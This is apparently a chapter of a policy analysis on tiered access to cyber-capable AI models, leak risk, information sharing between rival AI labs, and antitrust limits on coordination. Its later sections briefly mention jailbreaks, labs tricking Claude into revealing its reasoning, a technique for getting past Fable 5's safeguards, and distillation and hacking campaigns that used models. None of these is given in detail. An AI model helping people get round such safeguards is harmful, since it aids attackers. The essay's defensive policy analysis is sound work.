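Tiered access gives AI companies influence over which security firms succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models now provides a competitive advantage, as talent, data and infrastructure long have. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security products, such as Claude Security and the Daybreak tools, so they may be judging competitors' applications for access.

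Price and eligibility rules also favour established firms. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that Mythos Preview was still the most expensive major model when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out at less than half its price. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent work. A talented newcomer may have none of these. But the same rules keep out a criminal who registers a company to get access, and Anthropic would struggle to admit the newcomer without also admitting the criminal.

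A better defence of Glasswing's choices is that large organisations maintain the software everyone else uses. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a school that has never heard of Mythos can install the update. Such fixes help less at organisations that run old equipment or patch slowly. Just Security predicts that many of them will move to cloud services run by a few large companies with early access. That would probably improve their security, but a failure at one of those companies would then affect many more people.

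Smaller organisations can also benefit from a model without using it themselves. Anthropic lets approved security firms run Claude on a customer's behalf if staff review the results and the customer never sees the model's raw output. A hospital could hire such a firm and receive a list of flaws and fixes without holding an account that could leak. It would still have to pay the firm and make the fixes.

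Open-source maintainers have had more help than the first list of members suggests. They can apply for Defense Access as individuals, and PHP's small security team has OpenAI's Daybreak Red. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects secure their software. The credits pay for more use of Claude, which can write patches as well as find flaws, but not for volunteers' time to check and release those patches. Anthropic's original $4 million in cash may have been worth more per dollar for that work, since many projects already have more reports than they can handle.

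Allied governments object to a different dependence, on a private American company. Just Security describes European officials asking why such a company was making decisions that affected their national security. Anthropic addressed part of the complaint in June by adding foreign organisations to Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access.

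Ten days after that expansion, the American government cut off every foreign national, including those from allied countries, and later restored access to some American organisations first. It also helps review new applications for Anthropic's highest tier. An ally can therefore lose access in an evening after having it for months. This is a strong objection, and a lab cannot resolve it alone because it must obey American law. Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance which allied defenders keep access during a dispute.

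### More users and more leaks

Lindner thought the April leak was almost inevitable. He estimated that thousands of people had access to Mythos Preview across the first 40 or so companies, and said that each addition to the group made a leak more likely. This conflicts with the demand for fairer access, since every hospital or ally that joins brings more people and contractors.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of members. If each member organisation independently has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, the chance of at least one such leak in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%, with 50 members and about 87% with 200. Anthropic has written that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools. At that scale, the same assumptions make some leaks almost certain.

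A lab can still cut off an outsider who has borrowed an account, but not one who has the weights. The harm from borrowed accounts therefore depends on both how often leaks happen and how long each one lasts. In the same example, 50 members would produce an average of half a leak per year. If each leak lasted two weeks (the Discord group had access for at least that long), outsiders would have an average of seven days of access per year. With 200 members there would be two leaks per year, but if the lab ended each one within a day, outsiders would have at most two days of access.

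A lab could therefore admit four times as many defenders and still reduce total exposure, as long as it detected misuse much faster than Anthropic apparently did in April. Even detecting it within a day might be too slow, because GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest published run through a hardened test network took a little over five hours, and an intruder who asked a model for exploits would keep them after losing the account. Limits on what each tier's users can do also matter, because an outsider who borrows a Defense Access account gets much less than one who borrows an account from a team that tests power grids.

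## Information sharing between rival labs

A lab that closes an attacker's account protects only its own model. The young man in Addis Ababa used both Claude and GPT, and Chinese distillers have collected answers from several American labs' models. If rival labs shared what they know about attackers, each could act on what the others had seen. But they would also learn about each other's models and customers, and the shared information would be a target for theft.

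### What labs could share

| Information | Who gains | What a rival could learn | If the shared data leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of an attack on a lab, such as malware samples and network addresses | Every lab the same group might attack next | That the sender had a break-in, and perhaps which suppliers it uses | Attackers would know which of their tools to replace |
| Accounts used for misuse or distillation | Labs to which the user might move | Details of customers, and how the sender detects abuse | Distillers would know which accounts to abandon; wrongly suspected customers would be exposed |
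| Jailbreaks | Labs whose safeguards have the same weakness | Which safeguards the sender uses and where they fail | Anyone could use a jailbreak that still worked |
| Unpatched software flaws | Mainly the software's makers and users | What the sender's best model can find | Attackers could use the flaws at once |
| Test results for unreleased models | Governments, and labs with weaker testing | How far ahead the sender is, and perhaps when it will release | Rivals and investors would get commercial secrets; attackers would learn which model to go after |
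| Security methods | Labs with weaker security | Little of commercial value | Attackers could look for ways around them |

Signs of attack and security methods are the easiest information to share, because they give a competitor little help in building a better model. Sharing unpatched flaws is the hardest to justify, because a rival lab usually cannot fix another company's software, and telling it about a flaw increases the number of people who could leak it.

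Account information could be the most useful against distillation, but it involves customers' privacy. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that labs exchange account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. Identical prompts produce the same hash, so two labs can find a match without showing each other what the customer wrote.

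Changing a single letter in a prompt changes its hash, so exact hashes would miss much of a campaign in which distillers vary their prompts. Patterns of behaviour would catch more, but describing them would reveal how a lab's detection works. If labs copied each other's bans without checking them, a security researcher wrongly suspected by one lab could also lose access to every leading model at once.

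### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit for joint work on safety and security, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and the Forum's executive director still listed only these six members in testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). All six signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The agreement is voluntary, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, so a member that discovers a theft does not have to tell the others.

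According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; attempts to break into models or manipulate them; and dangerous capabilities, including offensive hacking. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also worked together on test data and guidance for prompts that could serve either defenders or attackers. The Forum gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether all six members contribute or whether any warning has stopped an attack.

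The evidence on whether labs share information about distillation is mixed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Two months later the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. Just Security quotes him as saying that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. Both accounts can be true if the companies compare signs of distillation but decide separately how to respond.

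The Forum does not include SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, or any startup. Chinese firms have distilled Grok too, according to the American agencies' September warning, so a distiller blocked by the Forum's members could switch to Grok, though it might be a less useful model to distill. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies, which would help close this gap if SpaceXAI agreed to take part.

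### Reporting to governments

Labs can also share information with governments that they would withhold from rivals. AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, receive models from several competing labs and can compare them without passing one lab's secrets to another. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a developer might brief officials on a new capability, an emerging threat or early results from its own attack tests. These exchanges are voluntary, as is the early access that President Trump's June order requests. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, used such exchanges before their joint cryptography statement in December.

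In its slides, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing between labs from incident reporting, in which a company tells an authority, within a set time, about something that has already gone wrong. Some incident reporting is compulsory. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and the code of practice that several labs signed gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights. The AI Office does not have to pass the report on to other labs, which may be the next targets.

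The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration organised by French President Emmanuel Macron in November 2026, is meant to improve warnings between companies as well as between governments. Its signatories commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". But in the full text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadline, does not define a serious incident and has no penalty for failing to share information. It has not yet led to a public alert.

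The first list of signatories had six states and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The Dutch government's version, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. An alert system limited to the signatories would therefore leave out two of the Forum's largest members and the government with the most authority over American labs.

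### The temptation to take without giving

Even if sharing were legal, each lab might prefer to receive reports and send none. Suppose one lab's reports are worth 3 units to its rival. The sender loses 1 unit through staff time, legal review and whatever the rival learns about the sender's business.

| | Lab B shares | Lab B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A shares** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
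| **Lab A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

In this example of the free-rider problem, Lab A gets 1 unit more by withholding information than by sharing it, whatever Lab B does. Lab B has the same incentive, so both withhold and get nothing, although each would get 2 units if both shared.

Repeated exchanges can give rival labs a reason to share. Suppose that a lab gains 3 from receiving a report and loses 1 by sending one, that each lab stops sharing for good once the other withholds, and that after every exchange there is a probability *p* of another. If both labs always share, each can expect a total of 2/(1 − *p*). A lab that withholds gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore at least as good when *p* is 1/3 or more. If legal risk and commercial secrets raise the loss from sending a report to 2.5, *p* has to be at least 5/6.

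This threat works only if labs notice when a rival withholds information, which is difficult because a lab that hears nothing cannot tell whether its rival saw no attack or kept quiet about one. In a group of six, a member that contributes little is even easier to overlook.

Labs have more reason to share a report when it also helps the sender. If two labs both cut off a reseller of fraudulent accounts, the reseller may go out of business, which protects them both. If that protection is worth 1.5 units to the sender, it gains a net 0.5 by sharing, even if its rival never shares anything in return. Labs should therefore find it easier to agree to share information about resellers than to share security methods, which mostly help the recipient.

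### Banks and the federal exchange

Banks compete too, but they have shared warnings since 1999 through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). A bank that receives new malware can send the technical details to the centre, anonymously or under its own name. The bank marks the report with a colour that shows how far recipients may pass it on, and other members can then block the same malware. When attackers began flooding American banks' websites with traffic in September 2012, FS-ISAC raised its threat level to "high" and members exchanged details of the attacks.

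Banks have good reasons to share information through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), because criminals often use the same attack on many banks and details of malware reveal little about how a bank makes money. An AI lab's reports can reveal more about its business, since information about misuse involves the product itself. FS-ISAC is therefore a good model for sharing signs of break-ins, but a weaker one for sharing jailbreaks and customers' behaviour. Its members also may not contribute equally, and there are few public figures on who contributes.

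Automated Indicator Sharing, a US government programme, offers better evidence. The Department of Homeland Security set it up to exchange threat data with companies, gave contributors legal protection and charged them nothing. In June 2018 Nextgov reported that about 190 non-federal organisations were receiving data from the programme but only six were sending any. That count may understate contributions, because an industry centre that passes on reports from many companies counts as one sender. But the department's inspector general later found that the number of indicators shared through the programme fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

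Legal protection evidently did not make most recipients contribute. The economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn had predicted this in 2003, showing that firms in a sharing group will try to free-ride on each other's security spending unless they are rewarded for contributing. The Forum could require every member to report certain events, such as a confirmed attempt to steal model weights, and exclude members that persistently fail to do so. With only six members, it could enforce this rule more easily than a programme open to everyone, though it would lose the reports of any member it excluded.

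### Antitrust law and threat data

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. According to Lawfare, courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering any justification, and these may include agreements between competitors to limit output.

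Sharing an attacker's network address with a rival doesn't limit anyone's output, so it is probably already lawful under antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat data. Lawyers at AI companies are still cautious, according to Just Security. In late 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and getting an answer from either agency about a particular plan can take months, by which time a distillation campaign may have ended.

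Antitrust law may also give labs a respectable reason not to help competitors. The Just Security article treats legal fear as central, though it concedes that rivalry limits cooperation too. Its authors helped develop the bill they recommend. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room to work together than the debate suggests, and the Forum's exchange of jailbreaks supports his argument.

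Congress gave firms clearer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Private companies do not violate antitrust law when they share cyber threat data for security purposes under the act. It also protects them from some lawsuits and keeps what they tell the government out of public records. A warning that hackers had broken into a lab's servers would probably qualify. But the act predates today's AI models, and Just Security argues that it does not cover newer risks such as distillation.

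Even this protection is temporary, so companies can hardly build a permanent exchange on it. The 2015 law lapsed on 30 September 2025 (Mayer Brown, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, 2025), and Congress later restored it until 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). A stopgap now keeps it in force until 11 December, so it may end within days. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, which has led to a deadlock (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

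The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill introduced in July, would extend similar protection to AI. Companies could share information and help each other counter risks that include distillation or theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and AI that substantially helps someone build offensive cyber weapons. They would have to prove in court that they acted in good faith and for security purposes, and that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served any other purpose.

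That condition could be hard to meet for distillation. Moonshot and Alibaba compete with American labs for customers, so a lab that helps other American labs block the two companies also protects its own sales. The bill's protection for sharing excludes boycotts. Labs could probably exchange evidence about fraudulent accounts under the bill, but jointly refusing service to a named competitor would be riskier.

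### Agreements to slow down

Labs could also agree to hold back their most capable models. Just Security explains that this might slow proliferation, whereas one lab holding back alone achieves little while distillers can use a rival's similar model. If all the leading labs waited, defenders would have longer to fix flaws before distilled copies appeared. But such an agreement would restrict output, and antitrust law treats agreements of that kind most strictly.

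In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations and that government mediation would help. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)).

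On 18 September, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They want triple damages and a court order for the companies to stop. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint contains no internal documents and relies on public statements and press reports. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as the acceptance.

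Executives' public support for slowing down is weak evidence of an agreement, because they can share an opinion without promising each other anything. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms that the companies were talking, though not that they agreed to a delay. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew of the legal risk. If courts accept that reasoning, lawyers may advise labs against requesting any permission, including permission to share threat data.

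The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's view that an exemption would protect the leading companies from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Yet in April the administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, so it evidently views coordination to stop a foreign competitor differently from coordination that would slow an American one.

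Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption for competing labs that agree to slow the release of new capabilities, though they thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that suppress competition. Another cited the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers* decision, which rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because it kept buildings safe.

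The July bill would still protect delays that companies agree on if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed limits. They would not need the department's approval, though it could ask a court to stop them. This is a large concession to companies that might profit from a delay, especially since the notice would stay secret. The case for protecting the sharing of threat data is much stronger, because sharing it does not limit any company's output and guidance alone cannot stop customers from suing. The Chamber did not ask its experts about threat data, so their answers are no reason to reject that half of the bill.

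### What sharing could have changed

Distillation is the clearest case for sharing information. Zhipu took solutions from one American lab's best model and had Claude grade them, so that lab and Anthropic could each see only part of the operation. They might have recognised it sooner if they had compared information. But labs were reportedly sharing signs of distillation by April, and this did not stop Alibaba's largest known campaign against Claude, which ran from May to July, perhaps because the labs had not discussed how to respond together.

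The Addis Ababa hacker also used two labs' models, but the labs had less to share because the models rarely flagged his requests. Those few flags might have led someone to check his accounts, where they would have found reports with prices for stolen data. A warning system would have helped only if one lab had first noticed what he was doing.

Labs could have prevented more problems by telling each other about jailbreaks and related weaknesses. Before Xint reported a related weakness at OpenAI, Chinese labs had tricked Claude into revealing its full reasoning. The methods differed, but an early, detailed warning from Anthropic would have given OpenAI a reason to look for similar problems. Likewise, Anthropic might have avoided the June shutdown if it had learned of Amazon's technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards in time to block it before the government acted.

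Labs could also have warned each other about suppliers. The breach at Mercor helped the Discord group find Mythos Preview, and Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through a supplier's software. Other customers of these suppliers would want to know quickly what the intruders had reached and how, and sharing this would reveal almost nothing about anyone's models. The listening device at OpenAI also gave other labs a reason to search their meeting rooms, though the news coverage was enough to warn them.

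News of PHP2Shell leaked even though the vendors who knew about it were under an embargo, so exchanging unpatched flaws between labs would probably have made the situation worse. Labs could still save maintainers some work by checking whether a rival has already reported the same flaw. Ideally, they would check through the maintainer, so that neither lab has to show the other its list of flaws.

Information sharing between companies would have done little to stop Peter Williams, because the FBI warned Trenchant and the company let him oversee the inquiry.
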